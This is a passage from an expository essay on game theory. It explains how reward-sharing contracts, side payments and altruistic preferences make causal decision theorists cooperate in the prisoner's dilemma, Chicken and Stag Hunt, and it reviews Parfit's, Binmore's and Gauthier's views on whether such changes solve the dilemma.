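# Getting causal decision theorists to cooperate by changing their rewards

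## Why causal decision theorists defect, and what it means to change their rewards

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the highest expected value, counting only what the act causes. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A CDT agent therefore defects, and two CDT agents end up worse off than if they had both cooperated.

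Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed many ways to avoid mutual defection. Some replace CDT with another decision rule. Others keep CDT and change the rewards by having players share their winnings, promise each other payments or receive payments from an outsider. The size of the transfers needed and who can guarantee them vary a good deal from game to game.

### The prisoner's dilemma

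The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the police hold two bank robbers, Tanya and Cinque, in separate cells, and a prosecutor makes both the same offer. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves serious time. If both confess, both are convicted, but the prosecutor arranges early parole for them. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both stayed silent than if both confessed.

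The table below shows the rewards used in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023). Each cell gives the row player's reward, then the column player's. Cooperating means taking the act that is better for the group (silence, in the story), and defecting means taking the act that is better for oneself.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
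| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so it is the row player's dominant act, meaning the act that is best whatever the other player does. The column player faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have gotten 3 each by cooperating.

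*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) builds these rewards from two rules: a player who defects gains 1, and a player who cooperates gives the other player 3. Cooperating therefore has a cost *c* of 1 to the cooperator and a benefit *b* of 3 to the other player. A lone defector receives both amounts, for a total of 4, and a lone cooperator receives nothing. A player's own choice does not affect whether it receives the 3.

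A Nash equilibrium is a combination of acts from which no player gains by changing its own act alone. Here, a player who cooperates would gain 1 by switching to defection, whatever the other player does, so no outcome in which either player cooperates is an equilibrium. If both defect, a player who switches to cooperation falls from 1 to 0. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, as Clifton (2020) notes of the prisoner's dilemma in general in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*.

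The welfare optimum is the combination of acts with the largest sum of rewards. The sum is 6 if both players cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does, so mutual defection, the only equilibrium, gives the pair the smallest total. Adding rewards assumes a common currency that every player values equally. Welfare could also be defined as the reward of the worst-off player. Cooperating with a defector would then lower welfare from 1 to 0, and Willis and colleagues point out that the prisoner's dilemma would no longer meet their definition of a social dilemma.

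If outcomes are judged by the sum of the players' rewards, a social dilemma is a game in which each player can gain by defecting, although all do better if all cooperate. Willis and colleagues give the example, among others, of farmers who routinely use antibiotics on their animals, which benefits the farmer but spreads resistance to everyone. They distinguish strict dilemmas, in which a player gains by defecting whatever the others do, from partial ones, in which a player gains by defecting only if the others act in certain ways.

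Clifton, following the sociologists Macy and Flache, separates two reasons to defect. Greed is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and fear is the loss it avoids by defecting against a defector. In the table above, both equal 1. In the game Stag Hunt, only fear is present. In Clifton's version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria in this game.

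### How a CDT agent decides

An act's expected value is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The act itself can change those probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who doesn't study because he reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass the exam, and also if he is going to fail. His reasoning has the same form as the argument for defecting, but it is plainly bad because studying raises his chance of passing. Dominance arguments are reliable only when the act has no influence on the circumstances they hold fixed. The prisoner's dilemma meets this condition because the players choose separately and neither can affect what the other does.

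Several philosophers turned this idea into a formula. The version that David Lewis gave in *Causal decision theory* (1981) suits games well:

EU(*A*) = Σ P(*K*) × U(*A*, *K*)

EU(*A*) is the expected utility of act *A*. Each *K* is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does now, P(*K*) is the agent's probability for that hypothesis, and U(*A*, *K*) is the utility of doing *A* if the hypothesis is true. The sum runs over all the hypotheses. The formula is causal because P(*K*) does not vary with *A*, so the agent uses the same probabilities to judge all its options.

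In the prisoner's dilemma there are only two hypotheses to consider. Either the other player cooperates, in which case one's own acts lead to 3 or 4, or the other player defects, in which case they lead to 0 or 1. Let *p* be the probability that the other player cooperates, and suppose for now that a player cares only about its own reward. The calculation is then:

EU(cooperate) = 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*

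EU(defect) = 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1

The same *p* appears in both lines, so it cancels, and defecting is worth exactly 1 more than cooperating. With general costs and benefits, cooperating is worth *bp* and defecting is worth *bp* + *c*, so the gap is always *c*, the cost of cooperating. The size of the benefit *b* doesn't affect the comparison, because a player's own act doesn't cause that player to receive it.

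The result holds beyond this table. If one act gives a higher reward than another under every hypothesis, it also has a higher expected reward, because both expectations use the same probabilities. A CDT agent therefore never chooses the lower-reward act, as long as its acts do not influence which hypothesis is true.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) expresses the same idea in the notation Judea Pearl developed for causal models. In the paper, a CDT agent computes E[U | do(*D* = *d*)], the expected utility if something outside the agent sets the decision *D* to *d*, given what the agent has already observed. Setting the decision from outside cuts its link to its usual causes, so it carries no information about the other player and the agent considers only its effects.

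Because *p* cancels, a CDT agent defects in the prisoner's dilemma even if a sincere promise or a good reputation raises *p* to 1. Defecting gets it 4 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. In Stag Hunt, the agent's choice depends on *p*. With Clifton's numbers, cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so a CDT agent cooperates whenever it thinks the other is more likely than not to cooperate.

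Willis and colleagues count a change to a game's rewards as resolving a social dilemma only if it makes a welfare optimum dominant, so that every player cooperates whatever it expects the others to do. They contrast this with the selfishness level, an earlier measure that requires only that a welfare optimum be a Nash equilibrium. If a game meets only the weaker requirement, two CDT agents may still defect because each expects the other to.

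This is all consistent with ordinary game theory. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* says "We don't need a new decision theory for games", since a game is a decision problem in which the uncertain circumstances are other people's acts. Conitzer and Oesterheld likewise observe that the traditional analysis of the prisoner's dilemma still holds for a follower of CDT.

The agreement is firmest when one act is dominant. To predict a Nash equilibrium in a game without a dominant act, a theorist has to assume that the players know each other's utilities, know each other to be rational, and can usually reconstruct each other's reasoning. In the prisoner's dilemma, where defection is dominant, a player needs to know only its own rewards. It is therefore hard to stop players from defecting by giving them better information, which is one reason to look at their rewards instead.

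Repetition can also sustain cooperation, because defecting now may cause the other player to defect later, and CDT counts that as a consequence of the act. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe the "grim trigger" strategy for infinitely repeated games, in which a player cooperates until someone defects and then always defects. With the rewards above, one can calculate that two players who both follow this strategy are in equilibrium if each values a reward in the next round at least a third as much as the same reward now. From here on, "game" means a game played once unless it is called "repeated".

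### Rewards, utilities and decision rules

CDT does not require agents to be selfish, because it puts no limit on what the utility in its formula may include. A player's reward is what the game gives it, before any sharing or side payment. Its utility is what it maximises, which may include other players' rewards.

Rewards and utilities are easy to confuse because writers use the same kind of table for either. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists utilities and explicitly assumes that the players do not care about each other, while Willis and colleagues list rewards. The numbers are the same for a player who cares only about its own reward. The prisoners' story comes close to this case by stipulating that Tanya and Cinque both care much more about their own freedom than about the other's welfare. Without some such stipulation, we can't infer from a table of rewards that the players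 will defect.

If a player values the other's reward exactly as much as its own, its utility is different even though the table of rewards stays the same. If the other player cooperates, it gets a utility of 6 from cooperating and 4 from defecting. If the other player defects, it gets 4 from cooperating and 2 from defecting. Cooperating is therefore dominant for this player, so it can cooperate while fully following CDT.

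A designer who wants cooperation can therefore change the game's rewards, what a player cares about, or the rule the player uses to make decisions.

Changing the rewards means attaching payments to the game. For a player who cares only about its own reward, these payments have to offset the extra 1 it expects from defecting. If an outsider fines every defector 2, the expected value of defecting falls from 3*p* + 1 to 3*p* − 1. This is less than the 3*p* expected from cooperating, whatever the value of *p*, so the CDT agent cooperates. It still chooses the act with the higher expected value, as it did when it defected.

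However, the agent must expect the payment to happen. This is hard to ensure when the players themselves have to pay. Once a one-shot game is over, a self-interested CDT agent gains nothing by handing over part of its winnings, so a promise alone gives the other player no reason to expect payment. Willis and colleagues therefore assume that players can make binding agreements, and mention legal contracts and self-executing "smart contracts" on a blockchain as examples.

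Designers can change what a player cares about without changing the game's payments. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, they do this by adding an "intrinsic" reward to the game's own, such as an amount proportional to the group's average reward. Willis and colleagues are sceptical of this as a general solution. They argue that such methods often don't explain where the extra reward comes from, and that an independent agent that cares only about its own game reward may have no reason to adopt the new motive. This objection seems right for agents with different owners, but it is weaker when one developer builds all the players and can choose their motives.

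Both kinds of change leave CDT in place. The utilities in the formula are new, but the probabilities still do not vary with the act, and the agent still picks the act with the highest total. (One may object that a game with different payoffs is simply a different game, and that nobody has then cooperated in the old one.)

Changing the decision rule, by contrast, leaves every number in the table and everything the player wants the same, but changes how the player uses them to choose an act. MacDermott and colleagues treat the decision procedure separately because two agents with the same beliefs and the same utility function can still choose differently. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the best-known alternative to CDT, an agent chooses the act with the highest expected value given that the agent has done it. An agent following EDT cooperates with an exact copy of itself, because the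 copy's choice matches its own even though neither choice causes the other.

An observer who sees two agents cooperate cannot tell from that alone whether they have unusual rewards, unusual motives or an unusual decision rule, but the difference shows when circumstances change. For example, a self-interested CDT agent that cooperates only to avoid a fine will defect once it stops expecting the fine. An agent that cooperates because it cares about the other player's reward does not have that reason to stop.

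## Two players who share a fixed part of their rewards

Suppose two players sign a contract before the game in which each promises to keep a share *s* of its own reward and to hand the rest to the other. Willis and colleagues call this reward exchange. After the game, each player has:

*s* × (its own reward) + (1 − *s*) × (the other player's reward)

If *s* is 1, nothing changes hands. If *s* is 1/2, the players pool everything and split it equally, and if *s* is 0 they simply swap rewards. The contract is binding and covers losses in the same way as gains. (Whether the players would want to sign it is a separate question.)

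### The threshold in the prisoner's dilemma

Without sharing, none of the benefit *b* comes back to the player who cooperates. With sharing, some of it does. A player who cooperates instead of defecting lowers its own reward by *c* and raises the other's by *b*. It bears only *sc* of the cost, since it would have handed over the rest anyway, and it receives (1 − *s*)*b* of the benefit. Cooperating is therefore better if:

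(1 − *s*)*b* > *sc*, or equivalently *s* < *b*/(*b* + *c*)

This condition does not depend on what the other player does, so cooperation is dominant whenever the condition holds. In the running example, *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, so the threshold is 3/4. The table shows the players' final rewards at the threshold and slightly below it, with the row player's first.

| | No sharing | *s* = 3/4 | *s* = 0.7 |
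|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **Row cooperates, column defects** | 0, 4 | 1, 3 | 1.2, 2.8 |
| **Row defects, column cooperates** | 4, 0 | 3, 1 | 2.8, 1.2 |
| **Both defect** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

At *s* = 3/4, the row player gets 3 from either act if the column player cooperates and 1 from either act if the column player defects. It is indifferent, and CDT permits both acts. At *s* = 0.7, if *p* is again the probability that the other player cooperates, the expected values are:

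EU(cooperate) = 3*p* + 1.2(1 − *p*) = 1.8*p* + 1.2

EU(defect) = 2.8*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1.8*p* + 1

As before, *p* cancels, but now cooperating is worth 0.2 more than defecting.

Willis and colleagues call the threshold the symmetrical self-interest level, or self-interest level for short. They define it as the largest *s* at which cooperating is strictly better, but no such number exists, because at 3/4 the players are indifferent. It is easier to treat the level as a limit that the players have to stay just below. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the same definition to games that unfold over many steps.

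Two CDT agents both cooperate in this game if each keeps less than 3/4 of its own reward. If each keeps 0.8, defecting is still better by 0.2 whatever the other does, so both defect, as they would with no contract. When both cooperate, the transfers cancel. At *s* = 0.7, for example, each player hands over 0.9 and receives 0.9. There is a net payment only if one player defects alone, in which case the defector gives 1.2 of its 4 to the cooperator. The players therefore need to be able to enforce this payment, even though neither has to make it if the contract works.

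The threshold depends only on the ratio of *b* to *c*. If cooperating gives the other player nine times what it costs, each player can keep up to 9/10 of their reward. As *b* falls towards *c*, the threshold falls towards 1/2 but stays above it, because *b* is larger than *c* in any prisoner's dilemma of this form. Equal sharing is therefore always enough in these games, because each player gets half of the total and cooperating raises the total by *b* − *c*.

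Willis and colleagues add that the level is the same if the players repeat the game a known number of times. The players treat the last round as a single game. Their choices in the second-to-last round therefore cannot affect what they do in the last, so they treat that round as a single game too, and so on back to the first.

Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves the level unchanged, but multiplying only one player's rewards changes it. Suppose the row player's rewards in the running example are doubled, so that the row and column players get 6 and 3 from mutual cooperation and 2 and 1 from mutual defection. By defecting, the row player now gains 2 and reduces the column player's reward by 3, so it cooperates only if *s* is below 3/5. The column player gains 1 by defecting and reduces the row player's reward by 6, so it would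 cooperate at any *s* below 6/7. A contract with a single *s* has to meet both conditions, so the level is 3/5.

In that game the transfers no longer cancel. If both players cooperate and keep 3/5, the row player ends up with 4.8 and the column player with 4.2. Both do better than under mutual defection, but the row player gives up 1.2 of the 6 it earned. Willis and colleagues discuss a similar game in which the row player's rewards are about three times as large, and equal sharing leaves both players with 6. They point out that the row player could reasonably object, and leave fairness to further work.

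### Chicken and Stag Hunt

In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player gains the same amount by defecting whether the other player cooperates or defects. In many other games the two gains differ, so one has to check each case separately.

Willis and colleagues build two such games, Chicken and Stag Hunt, from parts similar to those of their prisoner's dilemma. In both games, a player receives 3 if the other cooperates. In Chicken, each player also receives 1 if their acts differ, and in Stag Hunt, each also receives 1 if their acts match. (This version of Stag Hunt has different rewards from Clifton's.)

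| | Chicken | Chicken, *s* = 2/3 | Stag Hunt | Stag Hunt, *s* = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| **Row cooperates, column defects** | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Row defects, column cooperates** | 4, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Both defect** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In Chicken, even without sharing, a player does better by cooperating if the other defects, because it gets 1 instead of 0. The contract only has to stop it from defecting against a cooperator. Defecting against a cooperator raises the player's own reward from 3 to 4 and lowers the other's from 3 to 1, so cooperating is better if *s* × 1 < (1 − *s*) × 2, which means *s* < 2/3.

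In Stag Hunt, a player who expects the other to cooperate already wants to cooperate, since it gets 4 rather than 3. If it expects the other to defect, though, it wants to defect too, which raises its own reward from 0 to 1 and lowers the other's from 3 to 1. These changes of 1 and 2 are the same as in Chicken, so the threshold is again 2/3.

The same reasoning gives a general rule for two players. If a player gains *g* by defecting and the other loses *h*, then cooperating is better when *s* is below *h*/(*g* + *h*). The self-interest level is the lowest of these thresholds across all cases in which a player gains by defecting. The prisoner's dilemma has a higher level than the other two games because the other player loses 3 instead of 2 for the same gain to the defector.

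In Clifton's version of Stag Hunt, the threshold is only 1/2. A player who defects against a defector gains 1, and the other player loses 1. Cooperating with a defector therefore moves reward from one player to the other without adding to the total, so Willis and colleagues would not count the game as a social dilemma.

Sharing too little to reach the threshold can still help in these two games, because the agent's choice depends on *p*. Without sharing, a CDT agent in the Stag Hunt above cooperates if *p* is greater than 1/2. If both players keep 0.8 of their rewards, it cooperates if *p* is greater than 1/5. In Chicken, the agent cooperates only if the other player is likely enough to defect. Without sharing, this means *p* must be below 1/2, and with a kept share of 0.8 it must be below 4/5. Sharing a little therefore makes cooperation rational for a wider range of beliefs in both games,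 but only a kept share below 2/3 makes it rational for all of them.

### The selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, measure the same kind of conflict by adding to each player's payoff instead of dividing up the existing payoffs. Each player receives its own reward plus α times the total reward of all players. The selfishness level is the smallest α for which some Nash equilibrium of the altered game is a welfare optimum. They consider only equilibria in which no player randomises. A high selfishness level therefore means that cooperation is hard to achieve, unlike a high self-interest level, which means that it is easy.

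In the running example, each player gets 3 + 6α if both cooperate. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 + 4α, because the total falls from 6 to 4. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if α is at least 1/2, so the selfishness level is 1/2. For two players, Apt and Schäfer's general formula for this kind of prisoner's dilemma is *c*/(*b* − *c*), which also gives 1/2.

An α of 1/2 corresponds exactly to a kept share *s* of 3/4. When α is 1/2, a player gives its own reward a weight of 3/2 (1 directly and 1/2 as part of the total) and the other player's reward a weight of 1/2. When *s* is 3/4, the weights are 3/4 and 1/4. In both cases, the other player's reward counts a third as much as the player's own. With α at 1/2, each player gets 6 from mutual cooperation and 2 from mutual defection, and if only one player defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 2. These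 payoffs are double those in the *s* = 3/4 column above, and doubling every payoff does not change anyone's choice.

A multiple α gives the same relative weights as a kept share of (1 + α)/(1 + 2α). Chicken has a selfishness level of 1, which converts to a kept share of 2/3, as Willis and colleagues also find.

The doubling raises the question of who pays, an objection Willis and colleagues make both to this measure and to intrinsic rewards. However, Apt and Schäfer show how to scale the altered payoffs down so that they add up to the original total. With two players and α = 1/2, each then receives half of its own reward plus a quarter of the total, which is 3/4 of its own reward and 1/4 of the other's. Two players can therefore achieve the same incentives by sharing their rewards, without outside money.

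The two measures differ in Stag Hunt. Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium and gives the largest total, so the selfishness level is 0. But a CDT agent that thinks the other player will probably defect also defects, unless the kept share is below 2/3. *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) describes the selfishness level as dealing only with greed. Fear does not affect it when mutual cooperation is the only welfare optimum.

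The difference can also appear in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose mutual defection in the running example gave each player 1.5 instead of 1. The selfishness level would still be 1/2, since nothing has changed for a player facing a cooperator. But at the matching kept share of 3/4, a player facing a defector would get 1 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting, so both players could still defect. To make cooperation dominant, they would have to keep less than 5/8. Roesch and colleagues prove that when a lone cooperator gets 0, setting α to the selfishness level resolves a prisoner's dilemma only if mutual defection gives each player no more than the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and otherwise turns it into a Stag Hunt.

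Apt and Schäfer considered a stricter measure, which would require every equilibrium to be a welfare optimum, but found it unpromising because it is often infinite. In one of their examples, two players get 1 each if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is still an equilibrium, however much weight the players give to the total, because neither gains by switching alone. This is less troubling for CDT agents, because any agent that thinks the other has even a small chance of choosing A will choose A itself.

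Apt and Schäfer's measure can also be infinite. In Bertrand competition, two firms each name a price for the same product. The cheaper firm gets all the customers, and equal prices split the market. If both charge the price that maximises joint profit, either firm can nearly double its profit by charging slightly less, while the total barely falls. No finite α deters this. If the firms can share profits equally, however, each receives half of the joint profit and has no reason to undercut, so Apt and Schäfer go too far in reading an infinite level as meaning that cooperation cannot be achieved by such means. The level is infinite because each player also receives its own reward separately, and so weighs it more heavily than the other's however large α is.

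### When mutual cooperation is not the welfare optimum

Equal sharing makes each player want the largest total. If the largest total comes from one player defecting, sharing will not lead both to cooperate. This happens, for example, in a game where each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets −1.

| | No sharing | *s* = 1/2 |
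|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Row cooperates, column defects** | −1, 10 | 4.5, 4.5 |
| **Row defects, column cooperates** | 10, −1 | 4.5, 4.5 |
| **Both defect** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without sharing, this looks like an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. With equal sharing, a player who expects the other to cooperate gets 4.5 by defecting and only 1 by cooperating. If it expects the other to defect, it gets 4.5 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Each player now wants to do the opposite of the other. A CDT agent cooperates if it thinks the probability that the other will cooperate is below 9/16, and defects if it thinks the probability is higher. Two agents with the same estimate will therefore make the same choice, unless the estimate is exactly 9/16, and neither will get the 4.5 that each would get if one cooperated and the other defected.

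Many definitions of the prisoner's dilemma exclude this game because they require two cooperators to get more in total than a lone defector and a lone cooperator do. Here, two cooperators get a total of 2, while a defector and a cooperator get a total of 9. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) gives the usual reason for the requirement, which is that without it, players in a repeated game could do better by taking turns to defect than by always cooperating. In this game, taking turns would give each player an average of 4.5 per round, compared with 1 for always cooperating.

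In a game played once, the same requirement determines whether equal sharing gives a player a reason to cooperate when the other player cooperates. Willis and colleagues define a social dilemma more strictly, requiring that a player who cooperates raise the total whatever the other does. The game above does not meet their definition, because the total rises from 0 to 9 when one player cooperates but falls to 2 when both do.

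The players could still make cooperation dominant by giving away much more than half of their rewards. Defecting against a cooperator raises a player's own reward by 9 and lowers the other's by 2, so cooperating is better if *s* is below 2/11. But the players would then get a total of 2 when they could have had 9. This is why the self-interest level of a genuine social dilemma for two players is never below 1/2, although the contract allows any *s* from 0 to 1.

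The selfishness level of this game is only 1/9, and at that level it is an equilibrium for one player to defect and the other to cooperate, which gives the largest total. However, there are two such equilibria, and the players have no basis in the game for choosing between them. If both players keep the same share of their rewards, no reward exchange can solve this by making the right acts dominant. The game remains symmetric, so any act that is dominant for one player is dominant for the other, but the largest total requires them to act differently. Willis and colleagues make this argument about a three-player game whose welfare optimum also requires a defector.

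An unequal contract can do better if the players agree in advance who will defect. Suppose the row player gives half of its reward to the column player, who keeps all of its own. Defecting is still dominant for the row player, since halving its rewards does not change their order. If the column player expects the row player to defect, it gets 4 by cooperating (half of the row player's 10, minus its own loss of 1) and 0 by defecting. When it cooperates, the row player ends up with 5. Unlike the players in a resolved prisoner's dilemma, the column player has to predict what the row player will do, because it would rather defect if the row player cooperated.

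## Players who care about each other's outcome, and whether the dilemma is then solved

A player who cares enough about the other will cooperate without any contract. Suppose each player's utility is its own reward plus a weight *w* times the other's reward, and no reward changes hands. A player who cooperates instead of defecting loses *c* and gives the other *b*, which it values at *wb*. Whatever it expects the other to do, it therefore cooperates if:

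*wb* > *c*, or equivalently *w* > *c*/*b*

In the running example the weight has to be above 1/3. The table shows the players' utilities when it is 1/2.

| | Rewards | Utilities, *w* = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 3, 3 | 4.5, 4.5 |
| **Row cooperates, column defects** | 0, 4 | 2, 4 |
| **Row defects, column cooperates** | 4, 0 | 4, 2 |
| **Both defect** | 1, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |

The row player now does better by 0.5 if it cooperates, in either case. Only the relative weight of the two rewards affects its choice, so a weight of *w* has the same effect as keeping a share of 1/(1 + *w*). A weight of 1/3 corresponds to the sharing threshold of 3/4.

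The rewards themselves can be very different, though. If both players have signed a contract to keep 2/3 of their rewards, a lone cooperator ends up with about 1.3. A player who cooperates out of concern, with a weight of 1/2, gets nothing if the other turns out to be selfish, while the selfish player gets 4. The cooperator doesn't regret this, since its utility is 2 and would have been 1.5 if it had defected.

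The players might instead care about each other's utility, which includes the other's concern for them. Suppose each player's utility is its own reward plus *k* times the other's utility, with *k* below 1. Substituting one formula into the other gives each player a utility of (own reward + *k* × other's reward)/(1 − *k*²). Each player still gives the other's reward *k* times the weight of its own, so the threshold is again 1/3.

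Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, points out that pure altruists, who give no weight to their own interests, can face dilemmas too. For example, suppose an act takes 3 from the person who does it and gives the other person 1. Two pure altruists will both do it, and each will lose 2. Parfit therefore recommends "sufficient altruism", which at its limit is an equal concern for everyone, including oneself. People who weigh both rewards equally would not do the act.

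### Assurance preferences

The economist Amartya Sen considered a different change of preferences in *Choice, Ordering and Morality* (1974). Each player wants to cooperate if the other cooperates, but not if the other defects. Sen called the resulting game the assurance game, because each player needs only to be sure that the other will cooperate. It has the same structure as Stag Hunt.

In the running example, no weight on the other's reward can produce assurance preferences. The weight adds the same amount to the value of cooperating whatever the other player does, so it either makes cooperation dominant or leaves defection dominant. To have assurance preferences, a player has to care about something else, such as not exploiting a cooperator. If guilt lowers its utility from 4 to 2 when it defects against a cooperator, and its other three payoffs stay the same, it has assurance preferences.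 When both players have these preferences, the game is Clifton's version of Stag Hunt, so they can still both defect if each expects the other to. Parfit makes much the same point about people who are reluctant to free-ride. Each will do his share if he believes that many others will, but the reluctance alone doesn't give him that belief.

Sen also argued that people without such preferences may do better by acting as if they had them. Two players who care only about their own rewards get 1 each. If both act as if they had assurance preferences, and each trusts the other to do so, they get 3 each, which is better by their actual preferences. Sen concluded that morality could rank whole sets of preferences, not just acts.

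Sen's argument gives a pair of players a good reason to want both of them to change, but it gives neither a reason to change alone. A CDT agent that is certain the other will keep up the pretence gets 4 by dropping it. The argument is therefore more useful to someone who can shape both players, such as a parent or a designer, than to a player deciding what to do.

### Changing the situation or changing the players

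Parfit divides solutions into political ones, which change the situation, and psychological ones, which change the people. A government can make defection impossible, as with taxes that nobody can escape, or leave both acts possible and use rewards or penalties to make cooperation better for each person. Psychologically, fishermen who have been overfishing might grow lazy, and soldiers who are tempted to run might come to prefer death to dishonour. Parfit thinks the most important psychological solutions are moral ones, because they might solve any dilemma. People might become trustworthy, reluctant to free-ride or more altruistic, or come to act only as they could rationally will everyone to act.

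On this scheme, reward sharing is a political solution, because the contract changes the rewards for each act, not what the players want. If the players instead put a weight of 1/2 on each other's rewards, the solution is psychological.

Parfit observes that situations are often easier to change than people. But somebody has to change them, and in a large group everyone benefits from a new law whether or not they helped bring it about. Each person may then leave the work to others, so the group faces a second dilemma about solving the first. Two players with identical rewards can avoid this if their contract takes effect only when both sign. Each then expects a reward of 3 with the contract and 1 without it.

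Moral motives have the advantage that nobody needs to enforce them. Parfit's example is helping strangers. The law can't make it impossible to walk past someone in need, people who do so are hard to catch, and a system of rewards for helpers might cost more to run than it is worth.

Parfit also asks whether a solution abolishes the dilemma. It does if cooperating is no longer worse for the person who cooperates. If people cooperate even though it is still worse for each of them, the practical problem is solved, because everyone ends up better off, but whether they are acting rationally remains a theoretical problem. It is not obvious which case a player with a weight of 1/2 belongs to, because cooperating lowers its reward by 1 but raises its utility by 0.5.

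### Has the game been replaced?

The game theorist Ken Binmore objects that changes of this kind replace the prisoner's dilemma with another game rather than solving it. *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (Lehtinen 2011) sets out his view. A theorist modelling a game should put everything that motivates the players into the payoffs, including the sympathy and commitment that Sen wrote about, and must not change those payoffs when analysing the game. If the row player cooperates because it cares about the column player, its real payoffs are the utilities in the table above. Those utilities don't form a prisoner's dilemma, so the row player hasn't cooperated in one.

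Binmore defends this with the theory of revealed preference, which treats payoffs as a record of what people choose. He first asks what a player would do if it knew the other would cooperate, and then if it knew the other would defect. If the player would defect in both cases, he assigns larger payoffs to defecting. In his view, it is therefore nonsense to say that the player defects because the payoffs are larger, since he made them larger because the player defects.

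Lehtinen accepts that modelling a game is separate from analysing it. He also agrees that rational players defect in a true one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and that if someone cooperates, the payoffs must have left out part of that person's motives or constraints. But he denies that choices in a game can define its payoffs, because a player chooses an act and never gets to pick from all four outcomes. He adds that neither player knows what the other has done, so Binmore's two questions are about a different situation. If such questions are allowed, one could equally ask whether the players would choose mutual cooperation over mutual defection, and they would.

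Hausman (2015), in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, also denies that behaviour can define preferences, and uses the game itself to show this. Each player prefers the outcomes in which the other cooperates. The row player can't reveal this preference through its choice in the game, because it doesn't choose what the column player does. In the running example, this preference corresponds to the benefit *b*. If *b* were 0, mutual defection would be better for both players than mutual cooperation. A table built only from answers to Binmore's two questions would therefore leave out the preference that makes the game a dilemma.

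People who say the dilemma is solved can reply that they meant a dilemma about material rewards, such as years in prison or the money paid in experiments. The table of material rewards stays the same when players come to care about each other. Two selfish players get 1 each from it, while two players who give each other's reward a weight of 1/2 get 3 each.

Binmore is right about tables that list everything the players want. CDT agents defect in a prisoner's dilemma of that kind, and a critic can't bring in sympathy afterwards to argue that they won't. The players need not even be selfish. Suppose each gives its whole reward to charity and cares about nothing else, but they support different charities. Both defect, and each charity gets 1 when it could have had 3. As Parfit explains, such dilemmas can arise whenever people have different aims, and each person's aim may be the good of his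 family. (People who share a single aim can also fail, but for other reasons.)

His opponents are right that a table of rewards can describe a real problem, and that new motives are one way to deal with it. A sharing contract replaces the payoffs just as thoroughly as new motives do, and it would be odd to say that two players who have gone from 1 each to 3 each have solved nothing. The two sides can agree about what every player will do, but they disagree about which table to call the "prisoner's dilemma".

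How much people care about each other is a factual question. Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, accepts that most people will make small sacrifices for strangers, and that a few will sometimes make large ones. The economist Gintis (2005) also treats concern for other players' payoffs as compatible with the standard theory of rational choice, but he and Binmore disagree about how large the effect is. Any consistent behaviour fits some utility function, so Binmore asks whether a function fitted to one game predicts behaviour in another, and he thinks such predictions have a poor record.

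Binmore reports that somewhat more than half of subjects cooperate in their first laboratory prisoner's dilemma. Two surveys of public goods experiments found that about 90 percent of subjects end up contributing nothing. He thinks beginners follow habits from everyday life, where they meet the same people again, and then learn that the laboratory game is different. Subjects with a fixed weight above *c*/*b* would keep cooperating, so these results suggest that most subjects don't have such a weight. The results are weaker evidence against assurance preferences, because people who want to cooperate only with cooperators will stop when they see others defect. Binmore himself quotes an American tax commissioner who said that people who obey the law come to feel like chumps when they see others cheating.

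### Gauthier's constrained maximisation

The philosopher David Gauthier wanted to show that rational people would cooperate even if they did not care about each other. Baier (2009), in *Rationality, Value, and Preference*, explains that Gauthier based morality on a theory of rationality in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), and thought a moral theory useless unless each person endorsed its duties by their own reasoning. If he had assumed that people were altruistic, he would have assumed much of what he set out to prove. He therefore kept the payoffs as they were and changed the rule for choosing.

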